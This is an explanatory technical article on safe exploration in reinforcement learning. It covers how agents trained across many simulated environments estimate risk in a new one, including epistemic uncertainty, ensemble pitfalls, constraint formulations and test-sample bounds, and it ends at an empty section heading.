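# Safe Exploration Under Epistemic Uncertainty in New Environments

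## The problem of learning safely in an unfamiliar environment

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a machine learns to act through trial and error. The learner, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned the most reward. This can work very well where errors do no harm, as in a game or a simulator. Safe exploration is the problem of learning this way where some errors cause real damage. In a common version of the problem, the agent first practises in many environments where failure is harmless, then moves to a new one where failure does damage and it still has something to learn.

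In one driving task, a small self-driving car has to turn right at a corner and stop at a goal just beyond it. The agent driving it has practiced this turn many times in a simulator, where the car's width changed on each run and touching the edge of the road did no harm. Now the agent controls a real car without knowing its width. The quickest line passes so close to the inside of the corner that a narrow car gets round cleanly but a wide one puts a wheel on the curb. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) used this task among others in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* to introduce the two-phase setting and a method for it named CARL. They compare the agent to a person in a rental car, who drives slowly and takes wide turns for the first few minutes, watches how the car responds, and then relaxes.

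### The basic terms

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$ (the car's position, speed and steering angle). The agent picks an action $a$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. Each step earns a reward $r(s, a)$, which for the car rises as it nears the goal. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of choosing each action in every state. The agent searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

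Exploration means taking actions whose results the agent cannot yet predict, to learn from them. Many agents also learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The agent can use this model to estimate the result of an action before taking it.

The corner is a family of decision processes, one for each width of car. The width is the hidden environment variable, $z$. It stays fixed while the car drives, and the agent never observes it directly. It can affect both how the car moves and which states are dangerous. For example, a wide car can be on the curb when a narrow car with its centre in the same place would still be on the road.

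During training, the simulator draws a new $z$ for each episode (one run of the task from start to finish), and the agent may crash any number of times. During adaptation, it faces a single target environment whose $z$ it has generally not encountered before. In the setting of Zhang and colleagues, a crash during adaptation ends the episode, and they judge a method by how much reward it earns, how fast it reaches that reward and how often it crashes along the way. The motive is practical, since learning directly on a real system takes a great many interactions, which makes it expensive, and the exploration often makes it unsafe (*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, 2026).

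### What the agent could learn and what it could not

The car can end up on the curb because the agent doesn't know the car's width, or because a gust of wind hits halfway through the turn. Uncertainty about the width is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a gap in the agent's knowledge, which the agent could fill by learning more. Even a driver who knew the car perfectly could not foresee the gust. That uncertainty is aleatoric, because it comes from randomness in the environment that no amount of data removes. In *World Models*, their survey of learned dynamics models, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that planning has to account for both kinds of uncertainty, since every learned model is imperfect and most environments are noisy.

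Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can also combine. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) describes an automated taxi that does not know the day's traffic and cannot predict the traffic lights. The uncertainty about traffic is epistemic, since the taxi learns during the day which roads are busy, while the uncertainty about the lights is aleatoric. The direct route through the city centre has the shortest expected journey time, but it occasionally takes extremely long, when bad traffic and a run of red lights coincide.

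Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, which is fine as a first approximation. But another million simulated turns would teach the agent more about cars in general and nothing about the width of this one. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. A hidden fair coin fixes the answer at one location, while all the training data come from a second location where the answers are unrelated coin flips. However much data the learner collects at the second location, its uncertainty about the hidden coin stays at exactly one bit, but a single observation at the first location removes it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty can shrink depends jointly on the uncertainty and how the data are collected.

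The agent can learn this particular car's width only by driving it, and perhaps only by driving it in certain ways. If width makes no difference until a wheel comes near the curb, a hundred turns down the middle of the road teach the agent nothing about it. The actions that would reveal the width may therefore be very close to the dangerous ones.

### Naive adaptation, and what an average hides

The obvious way to use the two phases, called naive adaptation here, is to keep training the model on data from the target environment and at every step choose the action with the best average prediction. Zhang and colleagues include this method among their baselines as "MB + Finetune" ("MB" for model-based). It is a serious method that does adapt, but it takes no special care while it still has little data from the target environment.

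Suppose nine in ten of the simulated cars were narrow enough for the tight line. The tight line earns 10 in a narrow car and −20 in a wide one, while a wide, slow line earns 5 in any car. The tight line earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, which is more than 5, so an agent using naive adaptation takes it. That choice earns more over a large fleet of random cars. But the agent has only one car, and if that car is wide, it will hit the curb every time it takes the tight line, rather than one time in ten.

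Now suppose instead that every car is narrow and a gust of wind spoils one tight turn in ten, with the same penalty. The average is again 7, even though every car now has a small risk on every tight turn, whereas before, nine cars had none and the tenth was certain to crash. Driving slowly around the turn once or twice to find out more would help only when the car's width is unknown. Finetuning eventually corrects the model of a wide car, but the data that correct it may well come from the crash.

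A larger crash penalty can make the agent avoid the tight line. With a penalty of −100, the tight line averages −1, and an agent that maximises the average takes the slow way round. Several cautious methods amount to something similar. But a larger penalty works only if the designer can quantify how bad a crash is in advance and the model represents wide cars as a separate possibility. If the model predicts only the average next state, even an enormous penalty fails, because a car of average width clears the curb and the model predicts no crash to penalise.

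Training can also remove caution from a policy. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map, which it learns to do perfectly in every training zoo. With ordinary training, the robot learns to rely on the map. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it misreads more than 5% of them, peeking would have been the better policy, even though peeking did worse than map reading in every training zoo. This can happen even when the new zoos come from the same distribution as the training zoos.

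Ghosh and colleagues describe the new environment as a partially observed decision process, where the agent cannot see part of the state. The hidden part is which of the environments not ruled out by its training the agent is in. A good policy has to allow for being wrong. In their experiment with an image-labelling game that permits repeated guesses, a standard algorithm learned a policy that repeated a wrong first guess at every later step.

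### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers use the word "safe" in at least three senses, and results for one do not carry over to another. All of them start from a catastrophe, a state that the designer has specified the agent must never enter, such as a wheel on the curb.

The simplest measure of safety is the number of catastrophes that occur while the method learns in the target environment. Zhang and colleagues report this figure. It doesn't guarantee that the next car will be safe, and a method can score well on it while still crashing several times. Some work aims for zero catastrophes, including *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), which attributes its remaining failures mainly to regions of the state space where the agent's safety policy had too little pretraining.

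Then there is the cost budget. A constrained Markov decision process adds to the reward a cost $c(s, a)$, say 1 for every time step with a wheel on the curb, and a limit $d$ on its expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count this cost-budget formulation among the most popular. They attribute its popularity to mathematical convenience, since cost has the same form as reward and much of the standard machinery carries over. Many algorithms meet the budget only once training has converged and may exceed it before then. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require every policy that the agent runs while learning to meet the budget, which is the requirement that matters for a real car. The method in *Safe Exploration via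 Policy Priors* (2026) also provably satisfies its safety constraint in every episode, because it hands control to a cautious fallback policy whenever the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast would reach the budget.

"Safe" can also refer to a chance constraint on the whole run, which allows a probability of at most $\delta$ that the agent enters any unsafe state at all:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(s_t \text{ is safe for every } t\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

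*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) argues that requirements in robotics are often naturally expressed as a limit on the probability of a collision during an episode, and points out that such a limit is not equivalent to a cost budget.

A policy can meet an expected-cost budget and still fail a chance constraint, or the reverse. Suppose each time step on the curb has a cost of 1, the budget allows an expected cost of 1 per turn, and the chance constraint requires at least 99% of turns to be clean. A policy that clips the curb for two time steps in three turns out of ten has an expected cost of 0.6, which is within budget, but it fails the chance constraint because only 70% of its turns are clean. A policy that gets stuck on the curb for 300 time steps in one turn out of 200, and is otherwise perfect, meets the chance constraint with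 99.5% clean turns but exceeds the budget with an expected cost of 1.5.

A limit on the expected number of unsafe visits can also enforce a chance constraint, which limits the probability of entering any unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues show that this probability is at most the expected number of unsafe visits. If each unsafe visit counts as 1 toward the budget and the designer sets the budget at 0.01, any policy that meets it will avoid unsafe states in at least 99% of episodes. Designers often use this approach because the chance constraint is hard to solve directly. The approach is conservative, since the tight budget also excludes policies that fail very rarely but stay unsafe for a long time when they do.

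The phrase "with probability 99%" is also ambiguous. It could mean that every car clips the curb on one turn in a hundred, or that one car in a hundred clips it on every turn and the rest never do. In the constraint used by Mestres and colleagues, the probability is over the random course of events within one decision process. Vignola and colleagues instead bound an expected cost, averaged over noise in the environment, and guarantee with high probability that the agent's model of the unknown dynamics is good enough for that bound to hold.

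### Learning about danger from dangerous trials

An agent that starts with no knowledge can learn what is dangerous only by encountering it. To learn that curbs are bad, it has to hit one. This is tolerable in ordinary reinforcement learning theory, which mostly assumes that the agent can always recover. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) argues that nearly all of learning theory makes this assumption, explicitly or implicitly, even though a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

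The formal results are fairly bleak. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents that must, in the long run, act as well as possible in whatever environment they face. Such an agent has to try everything infinitely often, so every event eventually either happens or becomes impossible to bring about. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the title's term, incapacitated.

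Caution alone does not solve the problem. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that can always abstain for a guaranteed reward of zero, or act for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would earn a positive reward, and its average shortfall against the best policy never shrinks to zero. Vignola and colleagues likewise argue that without prior knowledge nobody can certify any policy as safe, so the problem is not well posed. Their proof assumes a prior model with a known limit on its error, and at least one policy that stays within budget under all dynamics allowed by that limit.

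Transfer lets an agent gain the prior knowledge in simulation, where mistakes do little harm. By the time it reaches a real corner, the agent has hit hundreds of simulated curbs and has data on where the wheels end up for cars of many widths. It mostly still has to learn $z$, which is far less than learning to drive. On its first real turn, it can choose a line that clears the curb for every width it still considers possible, then cut the corner more closely as it rules out widths. Naive adaptation starts from the same practice but ignores the spread of outcomes when it chooses an action.

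The agent's prior knowledge is limited by what it has practised on, though. Zhang and colleagues expect the target environment to generally lie outside the range of the training environments, so the real car may well be wider than any the agent has driven. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* goes further and argues that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet novel situations outside the laboratory. Its agent therefore asks a human or other mentor for help when a state looks unlike anything it has experienced. Asking for help, like taking the corner cautiously, works only if the agent can tell that it is somewhere unfamiliar.

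## How varied training environments become an estimate of risk

An agent trained in many environments has seen the same action lead to different results in states that look the same. It can use those differences to estimate an action's risk in a new environment, but the estimate's limits depend on how the agent's model represents what the agent doesn't know.

### One model for many cars

Suppose the simulator records each time step of every practice turn as a state $s$, an action $a$ and a next state $s'$, but not the car's width. A single dynamics model then trains on all these records. Zhang and colleagues pretrain CARL's model this way.

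The model has to output a distribution over next states, because no single guess fits every car. A common choice is a neural network that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each quantity it predicts. In one dimension, training lowers the average over the data of

$$\frac{(s' - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2 .$$

The fraction penalises errors in the predicted mean, but less so when the predicted variance is large. The logarithm penalises large variance directly. For a given state and action, the sum is lowest when $\mu$ is the average outcome and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance from it. If cars of different widths respond differently to the same steering command, no single value of $\mu$ fits them all, so training raises $\sigma^2$ to account for the differences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra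 and colleagues, 2018) uses this loss in PETS, the planning method on which Zhang and colleagues built CARL.

A model can learn about danger from the same records. Zhang and colleagues spread the practice cars' widths evenly between 0.05 and 0.1, in the simulator's units. When a car drives parallel to the edge with its centre 0.04 away, it touches the edge if it is wider than 0.08, as 40% of the practice cars are. A network that predicts contact from the state alone should therefore learn to predict a probability of about 0.4 for that state.

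To estimate the risk of a whole manoeuvre, the agent imagines it many times. It starts each run in the present state, draws the next state from the model, and feeds that state back in with the next action, repeating this until the plan ends. The share of runs that reach the curb is an estimate of the risk. Zhang and colleagues plotted imagined runs for one fixed sequence of actions and overlaid the true paths of cars of several widths. During pretraining, the imagined paths came to match the spread of the true ones. This is encouraging, but it is a visual check on one task, and they give no numerical measure of the match.

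### Splitting the variance

The spread that the model learns mixes ignorance of $z$ with noise. The law of total variance separates them:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s') = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}(s' \mid z)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_z\big(\mathbb{E}[s' \mid z]\big).$$

All quantities here are for a given state and action. The noise term, $\mathbb{E}_z[\mathrm{Var}(s' \mid z)]$, is the variance in outcomes within each environment, averaged across environments. The environment term, $\mathrm{Var}_z(\mathbb{E}[s' \mid z])$, measures how much the average outcome varies between environments.

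For example, suppose that a command moves a robot forward by 0.8 on average on carpet and by 1.2 on tile. The two floors are equally likely, and the noise on each has a variance of 0.01. The overall average is 1.0, and each floor's average is 0.2 away from it, so the environment term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and the total variance is 0.05. Once the robot knows which floor it is on, only the 0.01 of noise remains. A single move will nearly always identify the floor, because the two averages are four standard deviations of noise apart.

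An agent that knows only the total of 0.05 cannot tell whether trying the command would teach it anything. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues apply the same identity to a learned model in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), with uncertainty about the network's weights in place of uncertainty about $z$. They tested a version of the split that uses entropy instead of variance by using it to choose which data to collect next. In wet-chicken, a noisy two-dimensional simulation, choosing points with high epistemic uncertainty led to a test log-likelihood of 1.18, compared with 0.57 for points with high total uncertainty (higher is better).

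### What an ensemble's disagreement measures

A single network of the kind described above outputs only the total uncertainty. To separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, many methods train an ensemble, a group of networks with the same task. Chua and colleagues train five, each on its own resample of the recorded time steps, drawn with replacement so that some steps appear several times and others not at all. The networks tend to disagree more where data are scarce. Chua and colleagues treat this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and the variance that each network predicts as aleatoric uncertainty. Ensembles are still used for this purpose. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), for example, uses one to decide how long an imagined run should be.

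But this kind of uncertainty mainly reflects how much data the model has had. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes epistemic uncertainty as low for state-action pairs that occur often in the data and high for rare ones. If the agent has practised a corner ten thousand times, its ensemble's predictions will differ very little there, even if the agent has no information about the width of today's car.

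The following example is reasoned from the variance formula, and none of the works named here tested it in this form. Suppose the robot has unlimited practice on both floors, but the model isn't told which floor is which. In every network's training data, the same command leads to about 0.8 half the time and about 1.2 the other half, so every network settles on a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.05. Because the networks agree perfectly, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is zero, even though the current floor is still unknown. The networks have fitted the hidden floor as noise, and adding more networks would not help.

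Chua and colleagues write that epistemic uncertainty should vanish in the limit of infinite data. This is right for a single environment, the case they designed PETS for. Infinite data pooled from many environments would remove uncertainty about the mixture without removing uncertainty about the floor the robot is on.

For a single step this mislabelling leaves the total variance correct, at 0.05. The trouble starts when the agent plans several steps ahead. If the model treats the floor as noise, it effectively draws a new floor at every step, and the variances add up:

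$$10 \times 0.05 = 0.5 .$$

In reality the floor stays the same, so its effect pushes in the same direction every time. Ten steps multiply the difference between the floors by 10, and therefore its variance by 100:

$$10 \times 0.01 + 10^2 \times 0.04 = 4.1 .$$

The true standard deviation is about 2.02, but the model's estimate is 0.71, too low by a factor of almost three. This factor grows with the length of the plan. With the same numbers, it is about 4.5 at 25 steps, the planning horizon that Zhang and colleagues used for driving.

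Suppose there is a ledge 11.5 ahead of the robot. After ten moves on tile, the robot will be at about 12, and it goes over the ledge roughly 94% of the time. On carpet it will be at about 8, well short of the ledge. The true risk is therefore about 47%, but the pooled model, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.71, estimates it at below 2%.

Treating a fixed $z$ as noise can also make the planner overestimate risk. Suppose the same car, with its centre 0.04 from the edge, drives parallel to the edge for ten steps. The predicted chance of contact is 0.4 at each step. If the planner treats the steps as independent, it calculates a 99% risk of at least one contact. The true risk is 40%, because a car narrow enough to clear the edge at one step will clear it at all ten. The same error can therefore lead the planner to accept some plans that are too risky and reject others that are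 safe enough.

Some models have this mistake built into their definitions. Depeweg and colleagues use networks with an extra random input that represents unobserved influences and takes a new value for each data point. They classify the uncertainty it causes as aleatoric. An earlier paper on the same type of model, *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017), describes aleatoric uncertainty as not knowing the value of these inputs. This is reasonable for gusts of wind, which change from moment to moment, but it treats the width of a car as unlearnable when the agent could learn it.

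With finite data, the networks will disagree somewhat, so the effect is less clear-cut than in the example. Tests have also found faults in ensembles that are unrelated to $z$. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested ensembles on a robotic world model and found that no ensemble's spread accounted for its error, even one step ahead.

### Keeping one environment per imagined run

The remedy is to keep each imagined run in one environment from start to finish. PETS does something close to this. To evaluate a plan, it makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward with one of the five networks. In the TS1 variant, each particle draws a new network at every step, while in TS∞ it keeps the same network for the whole run. Chua and colleagues point out that the true dynamics do not change over time, and only TS∞ reflects this.

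TS∞ also makes it possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty over a whole run. The aleatoric part is the variance among particles that share a network, averaged over the networks, and the epistemic part is the variance between the networks' average particles.

Keeping a network fixed solves the ten-step problem only if different networks represent different environments. For the robot on its two floors, the combinations come out as follows:

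| What each network learned | Network during an imagined run | Variance after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both floors, pooled | Redrawn at every step | 0.5 |
| Both floors, pooled | Kept throughout | 0.5 |
| One floor only | Redrawn at every step | 0.5 |
| One floor only | Kept throughout | 4.1 |

Zhang and colleagues pool their environments and do not specify whether a particle keeps the same network. By this arithmetic, the choice would matter little once the networks had converged on the same pooled predictions.

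Chua and colleagues found that the method of moving particles forward made only a minor difference in their experiments, less than the choice of model. This is compatible with the almost threefold error, because their networks learned and acted within one environment at a time, so there was no fixed hidden variable for the sampling to get wrong. *HopCast* (2025) compared how well the methods are calibrated, meaning how closely the predicted ranges match the actual outcomes. It found that moving sampled particles forward was better calibrated on average than passing on only the mean prediction. It was also better calibrated than refitting a single bell curve to all the particles at every step, which gave overly wide ranges.

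Other methods keep the model fixed too. *Uncertainty-aware Model-based Policy Optimization* (2019) simulates the policy through each network separately, producing one trajectory per network. PEARL, a method for reducing emissions that builds on PETS and appears in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), assigns each particle to one fixed network every time it plans. Neither step guarantees that the networks differ in the right way. A designer who can still run the simulators could ensure this by using them instead of the pooled model. Each imagined run would draw one value of $z$ and use a simulator with that value throughout. Disagreement among the simulators could serve as a penalty in training.

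Alternatively, the model can infer $z$ from what has happened so far. Zidan and colleagues explain that a model that cannot observe the full state must build a belief-like internal state from past observations and actions. An encoder network compresses this history and outputs a distribution over the internal state. For the robot, that distribution would start evenly split between carpet and tile. The agent would draw a floor from it once per imagined run and keep that floor for the whole run, which gives the correct variance of 4.1. After one real move of about 1.2, nearly every run would draw tile, and the variance over the next ten steps would fall to about 0.1. A pooled model that receives only the current state and action cannot make this update without retraining.

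### Hidden even when everything is visible

The car's width is hidden because the agent has no sensor for it. Ghosh and colleagues show that the same problem arises when nothing is hidden. In their zoo example, the robot has a map that shows exactly where the otters are. But many ways of reading maps fit all the training zoos perfectly and give different locations for the otters in the next zoo, so the robot is still uncertain where they are.

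They formalise this as the epistemic POMDP, where POMDP stands for partially observed Markov decision process. It begins with a prior distribution over possible environments $\mathcal{M}$. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ turn this into a posterior $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$, which gives weight only to environments consistent with what the agent has seen. At the start of each episode, one environment is drawn from the posterior without the agent seeing which. The full state is then the pair $(\mathcal{M}, s)$, and the agent observes only $s$. The pair changes according to

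$$T\big((\mathcal{M}', s') \mid (\mathcal{M}, s), a\big) = \delta(\mathcal{M}' = \mathcal{M})\, T_{\mathcal{M}}(s' \mid s, a),$$

where $T_{\mathcal{M}}$ gives the transition probabilities in environment $\mathcal{M}$, and $\delta$ is 1 if the environment has stayed the same and 0 otherwise. The $\delta$ rules out exactly the mistake in the ten-step example, since it does not let the floor change halfway through a run.

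Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return in the real environment, given the training data, equals its return in the epistemic POMDP, provided the real environment is drawn from the prior. The best policy for the real environment is therefore the one with the highest expected return across all the environments the agent has not ruled out. This policy can be very different from the best policy for any one of them.

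One of their proofs uses two equally likely environments and three actions. "Stay" always earns 0. "Switch 1" earns 1 in environment A and −2 in environment B, and "switch 2" does the reverse. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in loses 0.5 on average with either switch, so if it cannot remember what happened earlier, it should always stay. But no combination of the two environments' best policies would ever stay, because the best action in each environment is a switch.

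If the agent remembers its rewards, trying a switch can be worthwhile. The first try loses 0.5 on average, but the agent then knows which switch gives 1 and can choose it on every later step. If the −2 stands for a crash that ends the episode, trying a switch may no longer be worthwhile.

The value of memory can be calculated for their image-labelling game, where each wrong guess costs 1 and the agent may guess up to 20 times. If there are two possible labels, to which the agent gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, an agent that tries the likelier label first and then the other makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. Without memory, the best strategy is to guess at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. The agent then picks the likelier label two thirds of the time and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average. An agent that always guesses the likelier label averages 4. Adding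 the same amount of randomness everywhere does not generally solve this problem, because a good policy is random only where the agent is uncertain.

To approximate the epistemic POMDP, Ghosh and colleagues developed LEEP, which trains four policies on different resamples of the training environments and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. LEEP resamples whole environments, so each policy trains without about 37% of them. When an ensemble resamples individual time steps, as PETS does, an environment that supplied dozens of steps is almost never missing from a member's training data. Disagreement among LEEP's policies is therefore more informative about what changes between environments, although it also shrinks as the number of environments grows.

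Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically, with 200 training levels per game. On new levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO scored lower on new levels than a random policy, but LEEP did not. They acknowledge that a handful of samples approximates the posterior crudely. The results also concern average return, and the best policy in the epistemic POMDP can still have a small chance of causing a catastrophe if the designer has set the penalty for one too low.

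### Where the target lies

The result about expected return assumes that the target environment comes from the prior. A learned spread also depends on how the target relates to the training environments. The target's $z$ may lie inside or outside the trained range, or the target may differ in a feature that never varied during training.

A car of width 0.075 is within the range of 0.05 to 0.1, so the spread will cover what it does if the agent has practised with enough similar cars. But the spread gives the risk for a car drawn at random from the simulator, which may be too high or too low for this one. The spread also depends on how often the designer chose each value. If tile were one floor in ten instead of one in two, the environment term for the robot would fall from 0.04 to 0.0144, even though the floors were the same. A designer who samples rare but dangerous conditions at their natural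 frequency will get a narrow spread and may overlook them.

The widest car that Zhang and colleagues tested has a width of 0.2, far outside the range of widths used in practice. When a car's centre is 0.06 from the edge of the road, every practice car clears the edge, since even the widest extends only 0.05 to each side. The predicted chance of contact is therefore close to zero, but the new car extends 0.1 to each side and is already over the edge. Nothing in particular would make the ensemble's predictions disagree either, since its inputs are the car's position, speed and steering angle, which are all familiar from practice. An encoder would not necessarily help, since it might represent the new car as the widest practice car.

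CARL nevertheless collided less often than naive adaptation at this width, probably because avoiding lines that are dangerous for the widest practice cars leaves extra room, which an even wider car needs. This kind of caution carries over when danger keeps increasing in the same direction beyond the trained range, but it can make things worse if the safe response reverses there.

If every simulated car had the same tyres, grip never varied during training. Grip then contributes zero to the environment term, no matter how many widths the agent practised with, and no imagined run includes a skid on ice. Bayesian updating cannot fix this, because an environment with a prior probability of zero will still have a probability of zero whatever the agent observes.

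Sometimes such a difference shows up in the model's inputs, as snow does in a camera image. The input is then far from the training data, and the networks may disagree, which is a useful warning. The variance each network predicts is less useful there, because Chua and colleagues found that it can take any value outside the training data and sometimes collapsed to zero or grew extremely large. They solved this by keeping the variance within the range found in training, which stabilises planning but prevents any network from predicting more noise than was found in training.

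If the inputs don't show that an environment is new, the agent can find out only from an outcome that doesn't fit. Suppose the robot moves just 0.3 on an unfamiliar floor. This is five standard deviations below the average for carpet and even further below the average for tile, so under a model that keeps the floors separate, it is strong evidence that the floor is neither. Under the pooled model, which has a standard deviation of 0.22, the same move is only about three standard deviations below the mean. Treating differences between floors as noise therefore means it takes longer to detect a third kind of floor.

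In another of CARL's tasks, Zhang and colleagues disabled one joint of a simulated running robot in each training environment, varying which one, and then tested the robot with yet another joint disabled. Joints have no natural order, so this test can't be classified as inside or outside the training range. The learned spread is more informative about the new failure if losing that joint affects the robot's movement in much the same way as losing one of the others.

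## How many training environments a risk estimate needs

An agent that has practised in only a few training environments can misjudge the dangers of a target environment, even when the target comes from the same source. The number of training environments needed depends partly on whether the designer wants a safer agent or a trustworthy estimate of how safe the agent is, since the estimate can require far more of them.

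### Lava on unfamiliar maps

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of training environments and counted the catastrophes. This is an early result from small networks on a toy task. Each environment was a five-by-five grid with walls, one goal square and one lava square. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, stepping onto the lava gave −1, and either ended the episode. An agent that had done neither after fifty steps received 0. In the harder version, Reveal, the agent saw only part of the map at first and uncovered the rest as it moved. The maps differed only in layout, with the same movement rules and rewards throughout.

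Each agent trained on between 1 and 1,000 maps. It then played one episode on each unseen map without further learning, so the experiment measured how safely it behaved the first time it encountered a map. Kenton and colleagues treated running out of time as an acceptable failure and touching the lava as an unacceptable one.

Kenton and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN) as their baseline. A DQN estimates the total future reward of each possible action (its Q-value) and takes the action with the highest estimate. After training on 1,000 maps, it was close to optimal on those maps but still did not reliably avoid lava on new ones. When it failed to reach a goal, it often ended up in the lava instead of harmlessly running out of time. The plot showing the share of unseen Reveal maps that ended in lava has an axis marked from 0 to 9%, so most maps ended without a catastrophe, though such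 a rate would still be far too high for a car.

Kenton and colleagues tried several modifications, and two showed most clearly what helps. The first was an ensemble of nine DQNs that started from different random weights. The agent averaged their nine Q-values for each action and took the action with the highest average. Suppose eight networks value a step into the lava at −0.8 and the ninth mistakenly values it at +0.9. The average is about −0.6, so the agent stays out, although it would have walked in if it had used only the ninth network. The paper shows a real case like this from an unseen map. Averaging removes errors that the networks make separately, but not an error that they share. It also doesn't use their disagreement directly, since two actions with the same average get the same score even if the networks agree on one and differ widely on the other.

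The second modification was a blocker, a separate network that estimates the probability that an action in a given state leads immediately to a catastrophe. It was trained on the states and actions from the agent's own practice, each labelled by whether a catastrophe followed. On a new map, the blocker rejects the agent's preferred action if this probability is above a threshold, 50% in the published example. The agent then proposes its next-best action, and the episode ends if the blocker rejects every action.

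Each modification made catastrophes less frequent, even with very few training maps, but neither eliminated them. With more than 100 training maps, the agent with the blocker solved fewer unseen maps than the plain DQN. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker was overcautious and rejected some safe actions. However cautious its threshold, the blocker recognises only the last action before the danger, so it cannot stop an earlier action that makes the catastrophe unavoidable.

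### When the danger takes several steps

On the grid, a step into lava takes effect at once, but in CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels, an agent that jumps badly lands in the lava about five steps later and cannot change course in mid-air. The Oxford machine learning group behind the lava maps (OATML, 2019) then trained ensembles of five agents with PPO on different numbers of CoinRun levels and found that averaging did not significantly reduce catastrophes.

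The researchers suspect that averaging makes the agent's behaviour incoherent over time. One agent might take a long run-up and clear the lava, while another might stop at the edge. Either plan is safe, but an ensemble that follows the first agent for three steps and the second for the next two may jump with too little speed. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, though it fits the difference between the two games.

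The ensemble was more useful for warning of catastrophes. Each of the five agents had a value function, which estimated the future reward from the current state. The researchers combined the mean and standard deviation of the five estimates into a warning score, meant to help a human decide when to step in. They tested how well the score predicted a catastrophe within one step or within ten on 1,000 unseen levels. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen state with a catastrophe ahead gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen state without one. An uninformative score has an area of 0.5.

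With 10 training levels and a one-step window, a score that included the standard deviation predicted catastrophes better than one that used the mean alone. The advantage was smaller with the ten-step window, and smaller again with 200 training levels. The decline with more levels would be expected if an ensemble's disagreement mainly reflects a shortage of data. All the scores were much less accurate over ten steps than over one.

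A warning one step before the agent lands in the lava comes too late, because the agent is already in the air and a human who took over the controls could not save it. A useful warning would have to come before the jump, about five steps ahead, when prediction is harder.

### What a clean record supports

The simplest way for a designer to get a numerical estimate of the risk in the next environment is to finish the policy, run it once in each of $N$ fresh environments drawn independently from the same distribution, and count the failures.

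Suppose there are none. If the policy's true failure rate is $p$, the probability of a clean record is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. Sixty environments without a failure therefore support an upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate, and a limit of 1% requires 299. A limit of one in a million would require about three million. If one of the 299 environments produces a failure, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the designer needs 473 environments in total to get back to 1%.

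Here, "95% confidence" means that a policy with a failure rate above the limit would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure. A policy that passed does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being within the limit, since that chance also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the policy was safe.

The policy can keep learning within each environment, as long as it starts over in the next one. The count then covers the whole procedure, including any mistakes the agent makes while it adapts.

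Repeated runs in the same environment add much less evidence about risk than they seem to. Suppose a designer runs a policy 30 times in each of 10 environments and sees no failures. If the environment alone determines whether the policy fails, as when a car is too wide for the path it takes, those 300 runs amount to 10 independent tests. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is then about 26%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent tests would give.

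### Why practice runs do not count

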